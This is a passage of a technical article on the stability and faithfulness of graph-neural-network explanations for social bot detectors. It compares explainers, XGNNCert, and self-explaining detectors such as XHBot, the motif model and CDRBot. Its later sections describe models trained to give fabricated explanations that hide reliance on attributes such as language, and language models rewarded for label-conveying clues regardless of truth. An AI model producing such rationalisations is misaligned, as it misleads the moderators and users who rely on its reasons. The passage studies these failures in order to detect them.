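Fidelity scores measure one explanation at a time, so they do not show whether the same account would get the same explanation again. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the label stays the same. An explanation can change when the explainer starts from different random numbers, engineers retrain the detector, the account gains or loses a few follows, or someone switches to another explainer. The measurements below come from molecules, proteins, academic papers and computer programs, not from social bot detectors.

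### Overlap between two explanations

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of links that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

If one run of an explainer lists the links from B and C as the reasons for A's label, and a second run lists those from B and E, the runs share one of three different links, an overlap of 0.33. For two lists of ten links, an overlap of about 0.5 means they share six or seven.

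An overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many links there were to choose from. Two random picks of two links from A's four overlap by 0.39 on average, so 0.33 is slightly below chance. Two random picks of ten links from 4,000 would almost never share any. An account with exactly ten links always gets an overlap of 1 on lists of ten.

The same formula works for each source of change, provided that everything else stays fixed:

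| What changes | What stays fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random start | Detector, graph, explainer | Every pair of runs |
| The detector's training | Graph, explainer | Explanations from detectors that give the account the same label |
| A few links | Detector, explainer | Explanations before and after, counting only links present in both graphs |
| The explainer | Detector, graph | Lists of equal length from two explainers |

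### The explainer's random start

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran several explainers three times each on the same GNN and compared the ten highest-ranked links. The table shows the average overlap on three of the paper's six datasets, next to the overlap expected from random picks in a graph of average size.

| Dataset | Average links per graph | Random picks | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
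| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

GNNExplainer, whose search starts from a random mask, was the least stable on all three. Its 0.80 on AIDS looks good partly because those graphs are small. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on each of five other datasets and found that 37% to 77% of the links differed between runs, depending on the dataset.

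Nerini and colleagues gave GNNExplainer a stability of 0.96 for links on node classification, which seems to contradict these results. They used a different formula, which compares the full lists of weights after scaling each to length 1:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2$$

Suppose one run gives B, C, D and E the weights 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, and the next run gives them the same weights in reverse order. The formula gives a score of 0.95, although the top two links are B and C in the first run and E and D in the second. Because GNNExplainer's weights are never negative, its score cannot fall below 0.29, even if two runs put all their weight on different links. A moderator who sees only a short list of links should therefore ask how much the lists from different runs overlap.

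Gradient methods have no random start, but their explanations can still depend on an arbitrary choice. Gradient times input gives B and C exactly 1 each, so a list of only one neighbour requires a tie-break, often the order in which the software stores the links. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied 25 molecules that each contain two interchangeable groups of atoms. Integrated gradients gave both groups the same total score, but in 6 of the 25 molecules the top ten links included only one group. In all six, swapping in the other group left the GNN's output unchanged.

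Such a list is identical on every run, so its stability is 1. When Xu and colleagues broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.80, although the explanations were almost always equally faithful. They fix this by listing all the tied links, which added 0.43 links per molecule on average. Exact ties are probably rare among real accounts, since two followers seldom have identical profiles, posts and links of their own. Near-ties should be more common, especially among bots run by one operator.

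### Retraining the detector

Platforms retrain detectors as bots change, and a retrained detector can give an account the same label for different reasons. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) trained four types of GNN five times each on 13 datasets, changing the starting weights and the data split each time. For each class, they used integrated gradients on ten varied nodes to rank the features, then compared the top 20 between runs. On two citation networks, the overlap was 0.90 for one type of GNN on Cora and 0.11 for another on CiteSeer.

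These rankings describe whole classes, so they do not show how much the explanation for one node would change. A high overlap also does not measure the quality of the GNN. One type of GNN reached an overlap of 1.00 on Squirrel, where another type classified only 32% of nodes correctly.

An unstable explainer makes it impossible to measure the effect of retraining. *GNNX-BENCH* compared explanations of different types of GNN on the Mutagenicity dataset. GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.42 to 0.43, hardly lower than the 0.47 between its own runs on a single GNN, so nearly all the variation could have come from the explainer. RCExplainer's overlap fell from 0.72 between runs to 0.46 to 0.56 between GNN types, which is better evidence that the GNNs relied on different links. Anyone studying a retrained detector should therefore measure the explainer's own variation first.

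### Follows gained and lost

Suppose a bot-like account F, with a signal of 2, starts to follow A. A's bot probability rises from 0.82 to 0.88 and its label stays the same. Any two of B, C and F now support the label equally well, so an explainer limited to two links could replace B with F, and the overlap with the old explanation would be 0.33. If B unfollowed A instead, any correct explanation would drop B, so the comparison should count only links present in both graphs.

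*GNNX-BENCH* tested how stable explanations are by adding random links to graphs. Explainers that learn from many graphs, such as PGExplainer, were more stable than GNNExplainer, which starts over on each one. All the explainers did worse on the dense graphs of IMDB-B. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) had already argued that an explanation optimised for a single input easily fits its noise. Their method, RCExplainer, instead looks for the decision rules that a GNN applies to many similar graphs.

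Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, measured something different. Their GNN classifies programs as malicious or harmless from graphs of how each program runs, with an accuracy of 94.7%. They made 20 altered copies of each graph, half with nodes removed and half with links removed. A graph with 1,000 links would lose about 17. They kept the copies that received the same label and had a similar internal representation in the GNN, then recorded the range of fidelity scores across them:

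$$\Delta^{+} = \max_i \text{Fid}^{+}(G'_i) - \min_i \text{Fid}^{+}(G'_i)$$

The ranges for fidelity-plus were generally narrow, and the matching ranges for fidelity-minus were somewhat wider. The explanations therefore stayed about equally faithful, but they may not have included the same parts of the program. After F follows A, the pairs B and C, and C and F, have identical fidelity, so this measure would not detect a switch between them.

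Follow graphs have more than one type of link, but most robustness tests use graphs with only one. Lu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Heterogeneous Graph Explanations under Structural Perturbations*, introduced RoHeX to explain predictions on graphs with several types. They showed how message passing in GNNs for such graphs amplifies errors in the links, so RoHeX filters out links that look like noise before it searches for an explanation. It then looks for the smallest part of the graph that preserves the information behind the prediction, taking link types into account. On several real graphs, its explanations were more faithful and more robust to altered links than those of the alternatives.

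Filtering out links that look like noise could make explanations of a bot detector more stable but less faithful. In a network where most neighbours share a label, a link from a bot to a human may look like noise, but the detector still receives it and may depend on it.

### Switching to another explainer

Explainers can give different results because they are designed to find different things. At a threshold of 0.18, CF-GNNExplainer selects the links to B, C and D as those whose removal would flip A's label, while GNNExplainer selects the links to B and C as those that support the label. The overlap is 0.67, and both results are correct.

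Other disagreements come from errors in the explainers. In the molecules with two interchangeable groups, GNNExplainer gave one group up to 2.93 times the weight of the other, although the two were indistinguishable to the GNN, while gradient methods gave them equal weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* notes that the ranking of explainers varies with the task and the type of GNN, so low agreement alone does not show which explainer is wrong.

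The method for turning an explainer's scores into a list of links also affects the explanation. Shokouhinejad and colleagues compared taking the highest-scoring links with building a connected subgraph outwards from the top link. When the GNN was given only GNNExplainer's explanations, it was nearly twice as accurate with the connected version at most explanation sizes. So two teams could use the same explainer with the same settings and still show a moderator different links.

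### Putting an error bar on a reason

Instead of a single overlap score, an explanation can carry an uncertainty estimate for each link or feature. Jiang, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in graph neural network explanations*, separate three sources of uncertainty, namely errors in the node features, links that the data may have missed, and the weights the GNN happened to learn. For the first two, they generate many plausible versions of the graph, compute an importance map $S_i$ for each, and take the variance:

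$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(S_i - \bar S\big)^2$$

Here $I$ is the number of versions and $\bar S$ is the average map. For A, gradient times input gives B a contribution of 4 divided by the number of neighbours. If the crawl might have recorded three, four or five neighbours including B, the contribution would be 1.33, 1 or 0.8. B's contribution then averages 1.04 with a standard deviation of 0.27. B counted towards "bot" in every version, but the exact size of its contribution is uncertain. This method suits a dataset like TwiBot-20, whose crawl kept only a fragment of each account's follows.

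For the third source, Jiang and colleagues train a second network to generate plausible weights for the GNN, then compare the explanations those weights produce. They tested the method on three sets of molecules. The results describe a family of possible detectors, but an account is flagged by one specific detector. Even if the explanations vary little, they could all share the same bias.

### XGNNCert

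Someone can also edit a graph deliberately so that its explanation changes while its label stays the same. XGNNCert, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, limits how far any small set of edits can change an explanation, whether accidental or deliberate. It works by voting:

1. A fixed formula assigns every possible link between two nodes, real or not, to one of T groups. The assignment depends only on the two nodes' numbers.
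2. The method builds T graphs. Graph i contains the real links of group i, plus every possible link from about 30% of the other groups.
3. The GNN labels each graph, and the most common label wins.
4. An explainer scores the links in each graph that received the winning label. A link gets one vote for each graph in which it scores near the top. The explanation consists of the k real links with the most votes.

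Without the invented links, each graph was so sparse that the explainer almost never found the planted pattern. These links never change, so adding or deleting one real link alters only one of the T graphs.

One altered graph can take a vote from the leader and give it to a rival, which shrinks the gap between them by two. Suppose that 50 of 70 graphs vote for one label and 20 for the other. The label then survives any 14 edits. For the explanation, let $n_l$ be the votes of the link ranked λ-th in it, and $n_h$ the votes of the rival that would have to overtake it before fewer than λ of the original links remained. The rivals include links that an edit could add. Ignoring ties, at least λ links survive any M edits for which

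$$n_l - n_h > 2M$$

If the two links have 40 and 29 votes, that holds for up to five edits. The guarantee covers edits up to the lower limit, here five, and is certain rather than probable.

Li and colleagues tested XGNNCert on three sets of artificial graphs and two sets of molecules. In artificial graphs with about 16 links and a planted house-shaped pattern, at least two of the planted links were guaranteed to stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edits. With PGExplainer and 70 groups, the share of correct links fell only from 0.740 to 0.725 on these graphs, but from 0.531 to 0.373 on one set of molecules. More groups generally allowed more edits, with some loss of accuracy.

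Running the explainer on 70 graphs takes about 70 times the computation, though the runs can happen in parallel. Storing the invented links also takes memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes. A neighbourhood of 1,000 accounts requires around 21 million stored links.

The invented links would cause a bigger problem in a follow graph. With 30% of all possible links present, each of those 1,000 accounts would have about 300 neighbours, and A's real followers would barely affect the average. The experiments classified whole graphs averaging 10 to 21 nodes, so they do not show whether voting would work for single accounts.

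XGNNCert also changes the detector. A GNN trained only on ordinary graphs mislabelled 35% to 65% of the mixed graphs at 30 groups, so Li and colleagues trained it on both kinds. In *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this general approach because a retrained model differs from the model that needed explaining. They add that combining explanations from different inputs or models can produce contradictions. A platform could avoid the first objection only by using the voting detector itself to label accounts.

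### What disagreement between runs means

An explanation may change because the explainer is poor, or because several parts of the input are each enough to produce the detector's label. If B and C are two such parts, and GNNExplainer names only B on one run and only C on the next, the better explanation is "B or C".

A tester can tell the two cases apart by running the explainer perhaps 20 times and scoring each explanation on the unchanged detector. The tester also scores random lists of the same length, because a poor explainer can return 20 different explanations that are all equally bad. B alone and C alone both have a fidelity-minus of −0.16, so switching between them reflects redundant evidence. D alone scores 0.32, so an explainer that sometimes returns D is missing better explanations. The tester can also swap the links that differ and check whether the score changes.

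*GNNX-BENCH* found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations hardly changed between runs even though the links in them did, and concluded that several explanations of similar quality exist. But it measured quality by whether the explanation alone produced the same label. By that test, B alone and the pair B and E explain A equally well, although B alone gives a bot probability of 0.98 and the pair gives 0.73. Xu and colleagues found that exact symmetry accounted for only 0.4% of the differences between GNNExplainer's runs in their own tests. The rest could come from near-ties, overlapping evidence or failures of the search, and comparing scores instead of labels would help separate these causes.

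An explanation can also be stable but wrong. In the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, saliency, which uses the gradient without multiplying it by the feature's value, had a perfect stability of 1.00 on node classification, but its pertinence for features was only 0.61, not far above chance. Edge betweenness, which ignores the detector, would score 1 for stability between runs and after any retraining.

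## Detectors designed to give their own reasons

Post-hoc explainers describe a detector after it has been trained, and their explanations vary with the baseline, the random initialization and the measure of faithfulness. A self-explaining detector instead outputs its reasons together with its label.

The best-known argument for building models this way comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models rather than black boxes explained afterward. If an explanation always agreed with the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin added that complex models are often no more accurate than simpler ones when the inputs are meaningful features, such as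 follower counts.

One reply is that most of a bot detector's inputs are not of that kind. Text vectors, for example, make up most of the input to BotRGCN, and a linear model over them would not really be interpretable. Another reply is that a detector's built-in reasons may not be its real ones. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, note that people generally trust built-in explanations more than post-hoc ones, and that this trust is not always justified.

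Designers have built four kinds of reasons into bot detectors: attention weights, explanatory subgraphs, counts of small link patterns and written clues. With each kind, a reader can follow some but not all of the steps from account to label.

### Attention weights

BotRGCN gives every neighbour of the same link type an equal share of the average. A graph transformer computes unequal shares. For each neighbour j of account i, it calculates a match score $q_{ij}$ from the two accounts' vectors and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

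$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{q_{ik}}}, \qquad x_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W x_j$$

RGT, a relational graph transformer published in 2022 by the team behind the TwiBot datasets, uses attention first to weight an account's neighbours within each link type and then to combine the link types. Reading these weights takes no extra computation, but the neighbour with the highest weight is not necessarily the main reason for a label.

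Suppose that A's detector used attention and gave B and C weights of 0.2 each, D 0.5 and E 0.1. The weighted mean of the signals would be 0.7, z would be 1.4 and A's bot probability would be 0.80. D has the highest weight, but its signal is 0, so it adds nothing to the score. Without D's link, the other weights would double and the bot probability would rise to 0.94, so the neighbour with the most attention lowers A's bot probability. An attention weight is a neighbour's share of the average, and it doesn't show what the neighbour's signal was or whether the neighbour raised or lowered the score.

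The weights for link types have the same weakness. In *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested how well such weights agree with other evidence. They used HAN, a network that, like RGT, has attention both between neighbours and between types of connection. The types in HAN are meta-paths, which are sequences of link types, such as the links that connect two accounts through a shared hashtag. They also tested a variant with attention only between meta-paths. They trained each network 100 times on each of three graphs, two of academic publications and one of films, with two meta-paths per graph. For every trained network, they recorded the attention on each meta-path and a gradient-based estimate of that path's contribution. The table gives the rank correlation between the two across the 100 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

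| Network | ACM (publications) | DBLP (publications) | IMDB (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| HAN without attention between neighbours | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Attention correlated closely with the estimate on the film graph, but for HAN on DBLP the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Removing the attention between neighbours restored the correlation on DBLP. This may be because HAN can compensate for a low weight on a meta-path through the weights it gives to neighbours within that path, so the meta-path weight no longer shows how much the path matters. The same could happen in RGT.

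Even a high correlation shows only that a path contributes more in runs where it gets more attention. If a path always had about 0.9 of the attention and about 0.3 of the contribution, the correlation could still be 1 as long as the two rose and fell together. Jiang, Ali and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as one of consistency, not necessarily correctness. The gradient estimate is itself an explanation that could be wrong.

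They also tested the paths directly by overriding the attention. On the film graph, the variant without neighbour attention put nearly all its weight on one path, but it did better when they forced it to weight both equally. Its attention weights had wrongly suggested that the second path did not matter.

None of these graphs contains bots. A detector's owner could run the same kind of test on RGT by removing one link type at a time and recording how the scores change, which takes only one extra run per link type.

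### XHBot

Bots that follow humans make averaging over neighbours less reliable. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for that situation in *XHBot*. The first of its three components reduces the weight of suspected camouflage links before any message passing. The second separately processes signals from neighbours that resemble the account, neighbours that don't, and the account itself. The third separates how an account behaves from where it sits in the network.

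To find camouflage links, XHBot uses the graph's Dirichlet energy, which measures how much linked accounts differ. In its simplest form it is a sum over all links:

$$E(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

The more two linked accounts differ, the more their link adds to the total. If A's own signal is 1, its links to B, C and D add 1 each, and its link to E, whose signal is −1, adds 4. E's link accounts for more than half the total, so a detector of this kind would weaken it most.

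If A is a bot that follows E to look human, this is the right decision. It would also help a real person followed by many bots, since the links to those bots would have the highest energy. But the energy depends only on differences between accounts, not on why someone made the link. A new user with a sparse profile and well-established friends would also have high-energy links, and the detector would discount the neighbours that suggest the user is human. In A's simplified detector, ignoring E completely raises the bot probability from 0.82 to 0.94.

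Another way to address the problem is to use separate signals for similar and dissimilar neighbours. If a detector averages all neighbours together, a human-like neighbour can only dilute the bot-like ones. A separate term for dissimilar neighbours lets the detector learn how much weight they deserve, and even that having many of them is a sign of a bot. The detector could also explain its score by stating how much came from the account itself, from similar neighbours and from dissimilar ones.

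XHBot's explanation module extracts a subgraph for a single account and recurring link patterns that help diagnose a community. The community-level explanations could suit accounts with thousands of followers. Dang and colleagues evaluated the explanations for fidelity and sparsity, and with case studies.

A subgraph of the links that remained influential after the first component would correctly leave out E, which hardly affected the score. But it also wouldn't show that the detector had discounted E. Discounting a link can determine the label, so a moderator would need a list of the links XHBot discounted as well as the ones it used.

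### Counting patterns of three accounts

The motif model by Ran and colleagues comes closest to the kind of model Rudin had in mind, because each piece of evidence is a count that a person can check. The model uses only follow links and the labels of nearby accounts.

A motif here is a pattern of links among the tested account and two others. Distinguishing patterns by the direction of each link and the position of the tested account gives 30 motifs. Also distinguishing whether the other two accounts are bots or humans gives 114. For example, the motif in which two accounts follow the tested account splits into three, with two bots, two humans or one of each.

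For each pattern i, the model finds every pair of accounts (B, C) that forms it with the target A, and adds up the evidence:

$$\tilde r_A = \sum_{(B,C)\in S_i(A)} \log\left(a\;\frac{N_b(B,C)+1}{N_h(B,C)+1}\right), \qquad a = \frac{f_h}{f_b}$$

$S_i(A)$ is the set of such pairs. $N_b(B,C)$ is the number of bots that form the same pattern with B and C, and $N_h(B,C)$ is the number of humans that do. Adding 1 to both avoids division by zero. The fractions of humans and bots in the data, $f_h$ and $f_b$, correct for one class being more common. TwiBot-20 has 5,237 labelled humans and 6,589 labelled bots, so a is 0.79.

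Suppose B and C both follow the same four other accounts, all of them bots. This pair contributes log(0.79 × 5/1) = 1.38, which multiplies the odds that A is a bot by about 4. If one bot and seven humans follow both D and E, that pair contributes log(0.79 × 2/8) = −1.62, which divides the odds by about 5. A moderator could read the first contribution as "B and C both follow the same four other accounts, and all four are bots". Each contribution has a sign as well as a size, unlike an attention weight.

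The final label is harder to interpret because Ran and colleagues pass the 114 scores to XGBoost instead of adding them together. Explaining the label therefore still requires a method such as SHAP, though the explanation would at least be in terms of named patterns.

The sum within each pattern also relies on the naive Bayes assumption that pairs provide independent evidence. The pairs aren't independent, because the same follower appears in many of them. If an account has 1,000 followers, each follower belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so one suspicious follower could count hundreds of times. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may rarely hold.

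On TwiBot-20, the 114 patterns gave an F1 of 0.863, compared with 0.833 for BotRGCN, the best of the ten baselines. The 30 patterns without neighbours' labels together reached only 0.783, so much of the model's accuracy comes from knowing those labels. When used alone, 21 of the 30 led the classifier to label nearly every account a bot, which gives an F1 of about 0.74 on this data without any detection. The graph is so sparse that few accounts form any particular pattern.

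This is a serious limitation in practice because most accounts in the TwiBot-20 graph have no label. A platform would have to get the missing labels from moderators or another detector, and a wrong label on one account would then become evidence against its neighbours.

Labels can also leak into the test. Suppose A is the only labelled account that B and C both follow. If the counts include A, the ratio is 2/1 when A is a bot and 1/2 when A is human, so the ratio reveals A's label. A fair test has to leave the tested accounts' labels out of both the counts and the patterns. Ran and colleagues describe ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the accounts serves once as the test set, but do not describe leaving out these labels.

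Their method for choosing patterns has a further catch. They calculate the highest AUC that a pattern could give, from the share of bots $p_1$ and the share of humans $p_2$ that have it:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{upper}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}{2}$$

If 30% of bots and 20% of humans have a pattern, the upper limit on its AUC is 0.72. The formula assumes that the model ranks accounts with the pattern perfectly, so a pattern that every account has gets a limit of 1 even if it doesn't help distinguish bots from humans. The limit therefore measures how many accounts a pattern covers. On two datasets, some patterns had limits above 0.9, but none of these reached an AUC of 0.8. Keeping only the patterns with limits above 0.7 lowered the F1 on TwiBot-20 from 0.863 to 0.806.

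### CDRBot's written clues

Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced CDRBot in *Exploring and Distilling Multi-Dimensional Clues for Interpretable Social Bot Detection*. It writes four short texts about each account, covering its profile, the content of its posts, its interactions with others and its patterns of activity, and labels the account on the basis of those texts. A moderator would probably find them easier to use than a list of scores. CDRBot is a set of language models, not a GNN, and it uses the network by reading text descriptions of the account's followers and the accounts it follows.

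The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, 6,801 TwiBot-20 training accounts together with the true label of each, and asked it to write clues supporting that label.
2. They kept clues for accounts that a small model had mislabelled from the raw data but labelled correctly from the clues. They removed clues that stated the label outright.
3. They trained four models on these examples, one for each kind of clue, and then improved them by reinforcement learning.
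4. They trained a fifth model to output a label after reading only the four clues.

The reward in the third step shows what the clues are optimised for:

$$R = 0.7\; I[\hat y = y] + 0.3\; I[64 \le \text{length} \le 196]$$

I is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is 1 if a small frozen model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, infers the true label y from the clue alone. The second is 1 if the clue has a suitable number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Han and colleagues added the length condition because without it the clues increasingly turned into plain predictions. The reward does not compare the clue with the account, so an invented detail that leads to the right label gets the same reward as a true one.

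In this work, a clue counts as faithful if a model can recover the label from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled 58.4% of accounts correctly from the raw data and 99.4% from the starting clues. But DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct label when it wrote those clues. Without the label, it classified only 63% of accounts correctly, so for more than a third it wrote reasons for a conclusion it would not have reached itself. The 99.4% shows that the clues convey the label they were written to support.

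To separate the two explanations, the researchers could give DeepSeek-R1 the wrong label for some accounts and check which label the small model infers from the resulting clues. If it mostly inferred the wrong label, the clues would reflect the label in the prompt rather than the evidence. If the clues depended on the facts, recovery of the label would fall towards the level achieved with raw data.

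The trained clue writers do not see the label, but each has learned to write text from which another model can tell it. They could do this by summarising the relevant facts, or by classifying the account internally and writing in a tone that matches the result. The published examples contain some of both. For one account, the clue about interactions describes replies that ignore the original post, while the clue about activity mentions repeated hashtags but also reports "hallmark bot-like behaviors". The check for leaked labels in the starting clues searched for phrases such as "a bot" and could miss wording like this.

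CDRBot's clues have one advantage over most explanations. The last model receives only these four texts, so they contain all the information about the account that it used to assign the label, and anyone can edit a clue and check whether the label changes. But the clues don't show how the earlier step turned the account into text. A faithful explanation of CDRBot's reasoning would also have to cover why the clues include those facts and use that tone.

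Other checks address whether the clues are true, which is useful to a moderator in any case. More than 95% of the hashtags and mentions in the starting clues appeared in the account's data, as did nearly 60% of the quoted examples. These shares were somewhat lower in the clues that the trained models wrote. Six annotators rated samples of these clues and gave average scores of 0.91 to 0.93 out of 1 for being based on the account's data. Their scores for "faithfulness" were 0.78 to 0.86, but these measured whether the analysis was plausible and matched the account's correct category.

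An accurate clue can also lead to the wrong label. One clue correctly described the official account of a television series as having more than two million followers and following few accounts, and likened it to an institutional or promotional account. The model classified the account as a bot, although the dataset labels it human. A moderator who read the clue could still spot the mistake, because the clue identifies the kind of account.

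### Whether readable reasons cost accuracy

Published F1 scores on TwiBot-20 seem to support Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The table lists each detector's score from the study that measured it.

| Detector | XHBot study | CDRBot study | Motif study |
|---|---|---|---|
| XHBot | 0.947 | – | – |
| CDRBot | – | 0.891 | – |
| RGT | – | 0.877 | 0.797 |
| BotRGCN | – | 0.874 | 0.833 |
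| Motif model | – | – | 0.863 |

Each new detector scored highest in its own study, but the scores are not comparable across columns. RGT's two scores differ by 0.08, about as much as the gap between XHBot and its competitors. Dang and colleagues report a 9.64% improvement over their baselines, which include RGT. If they compared XHBot with the best of these, that baseline had an F1 of about 0.85 or 0.86, lower than either older detector's score in the CDRBot study. Another of their baselines, *HW-GNN* (2025), had a reported average gain of 4.3% over earlier methods on several datasets. XHBot's score of 0.947 is striking for a dataset whose labels contain errors, and it needs replication by a team that runs all the detectors under the same conditions.

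CDRBot's advantage over graph-based detectors on TwiBot-22 depends on how F1 is calculated. The CDRBot study reports an F1 of 0.736 for CDRBot and 0.567 for BotDGT, the best graph-based detector. But CDRBot's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if its precision and recall are averages over bots and humans, while those of the graph-based detectors are for bots alone. Averaging over both classes would give BotDGT an F1 of about 0.71. BotDGT's accuracy was slightly higher than CDRBot's, at 79.0% against 77.7%.

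The motif study's results on TwiBot-22 are also hard to compare with others, because its classifiers ran on balanced samples of bots and humans, while humans make up 88% of the labelled accounts in its version of the dataset. So the evidence suggests that detectors that give their own reasons can compete with opaque ones, but not that they are better.

### Explanations that carry only the label

CDRBot separates the model that produces the reasons from the model that turns them into a label. Most self-explaining GNNs have the same structure. An extractor e selects a subgraph R of the input G, and a classifier g predicts the label from it:

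$$f(G) = g(R), \qquad R = e(G)$$

Training rewards correct labels and small subgraphs. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed that the best explanation under this objective is the smallest subgraph that still gets the same label on its own. This result assumes that the network is perfectly accurate and that its extractor either keeps or drops each part of the graph.

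Such explanations can be the same for detectors with very different rules. One detector might flag an account if any of its followers is a bot, and another only if all of them are. For every account that both flag, the smallest sufficient subgraph is the same, a single bot follower. But only the first detector would flag a journalist with one bot among thousands of followers. The explanation doesn't show whether the rule is "any" or "all", which the journalist would need to know to contest the label.

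The objective does suit labels that depend only on whether some pattern is present. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest explanation then also guarantees the label, whatever else the graph contains. For other tasks, they propose adding interpretable rules over features as a second channel, so that the subgraph only has to explain what depends on links. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combination matched or beat ordinary self-explaining GNNs. A bot detector could use one channel for profile features and the other for follows, though the experiments classified whole graphs, not individual accounts.

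In a more serious failure, the explanation can have nothing to do with the evidence. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial graphs of red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node in every graph. The correct label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. A network can classify perfectly if its extractor counts the colours, then returns the violet node when there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means one label and green the other. A user would see a perfectly accurate network that gives "violet node" as its reason, although every graph has a violet node.

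They prove that this solution is optimal under the training objectives of five self-explaining GNNs. It requires only that some nodes, one for each label, occur in every graph. A preference for short explanations does not discourage the solution, because no explanation can be smaller than a single node.

Something similar could happen in a follow graph where two default accounts, P and Q, follow every user. The extractor could compute the whole bot score from the real neighbours, then return P for bots and Q for humans. A would be told that it was flagged because P follows it. The equivalent in a written explanation would be a clue whose tone conveys the label but whose facts are true of almost everyone.

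The developer of a detector could also produce such explanations on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of self-explaining GNN to return chosen irrelevant parts of the input, such as background pixels in images or punctuation in sentences. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the chosen parts with an F1 of at least 0.92, and accuracy changed little or improved in most cases. A company could use this method to hide a detector's reliance on an attribute such as a user's language. Plausible explanations can hide such reliance too. In a further experiment, the networks returned explanations that closely matched human expectations while also relying on attributes the explanations left out.

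The problem can also arise by accident. In ordinary training with strong pressure towards short explanations, one network classified images of digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. Another classified the sentiment of sentences with 83% accuracy and mostly highlighted words that express emotion, as a person would. The same design can therefore give good explanations on one dataset and meaningless ones on another, and Azzolin and colleagues note that developers cannot control which they get.

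### Why common tests accept them

Fidelity-minus tests whether the explanation alone produces the same label, and an explanation that encodes the label can pass. For example, account H has the same profile as A, B follows it, and it is linked to three accounts like E. Its mean signal is −0.25 and its bot probability is 0.38, so its label is "human" and the extractor returns Q. If the test keeps only Q, no real neighbours remain and the probability is 0.50, which does not exceed the threshold. The extractor returns Q again, the label stays "human", and the explanation passes.

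Tests that delete only links also cannot expose a detector that decides from an account's profile but cites P or Q as its reason, because deleting links would never change the label. This happened with the coloured nodes, whose label depends on the nodes and not on the links between them.

Azzolin and colleagues used their deliberately manipulated networks to check how often each test rejected explanations known to be false. The table gives the results for one of the three networks, GSAT. Each test could try up to 50 changes to each graph.

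| Test | Coloured nodes | Digit images | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Fidelity-plus | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Robust fidelity-minus | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Extension sufficiency test | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Every explanation in this experiment was fabricated, so a perfect test would have rejected them all. Fidelity-plus accepted 95% of the false explanations for molecules. Fidelity is also one of the two measures that Dang and colleagues report for XHBot, so good fidelity scores would not rule out this failure there. If XHBot computes its label from the whole graph and extracts a subgraph afterwards, the label does not depend on the subgraph, so this failure cannot occur, but the usual doubts about post-hoc explainers apply.

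The last row is their proposal, the extension sufficiency test (EST). It keeps the explanation R and puts back different parts of the rest of the input, looking for the combination that changes the output most:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here d measures the difference between two outputs and can record only whether the label changed. For H, keeping Q and putting back only B raises the bot probability to 0.98, so the label flips and the test rejects Q. An explanation that guaranteed the label would pass the test whatever else was put back.

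The test gives sensible results for A's original detector. B alone passes because the bot probability is at least 0.66 for every combination of neighbours that includes B. D alone fails because D and E together give a probability of 0.27. The test therefore accepts B as sufficient without implying that C was irrelevant.

EST has limits that matter for follow graphs. It may reject a faithful explanation if a partial graph confuses the detector, which Azzolin and colleagues accept in order to catch false ones. It cannot detect irrelevant accounts listed alongside the real reasons. There are also too many combinations to try them all, so a tester has to sample them. For the version of A with 4,000 neighbours, nearly every large random sample would have a mean signal close to 0.75 and keep the label "bot". A false explanation would then pass unless the tester deliberately tried combinations made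 up mostly of human-like accounts.

### Running a detector on its own explanation

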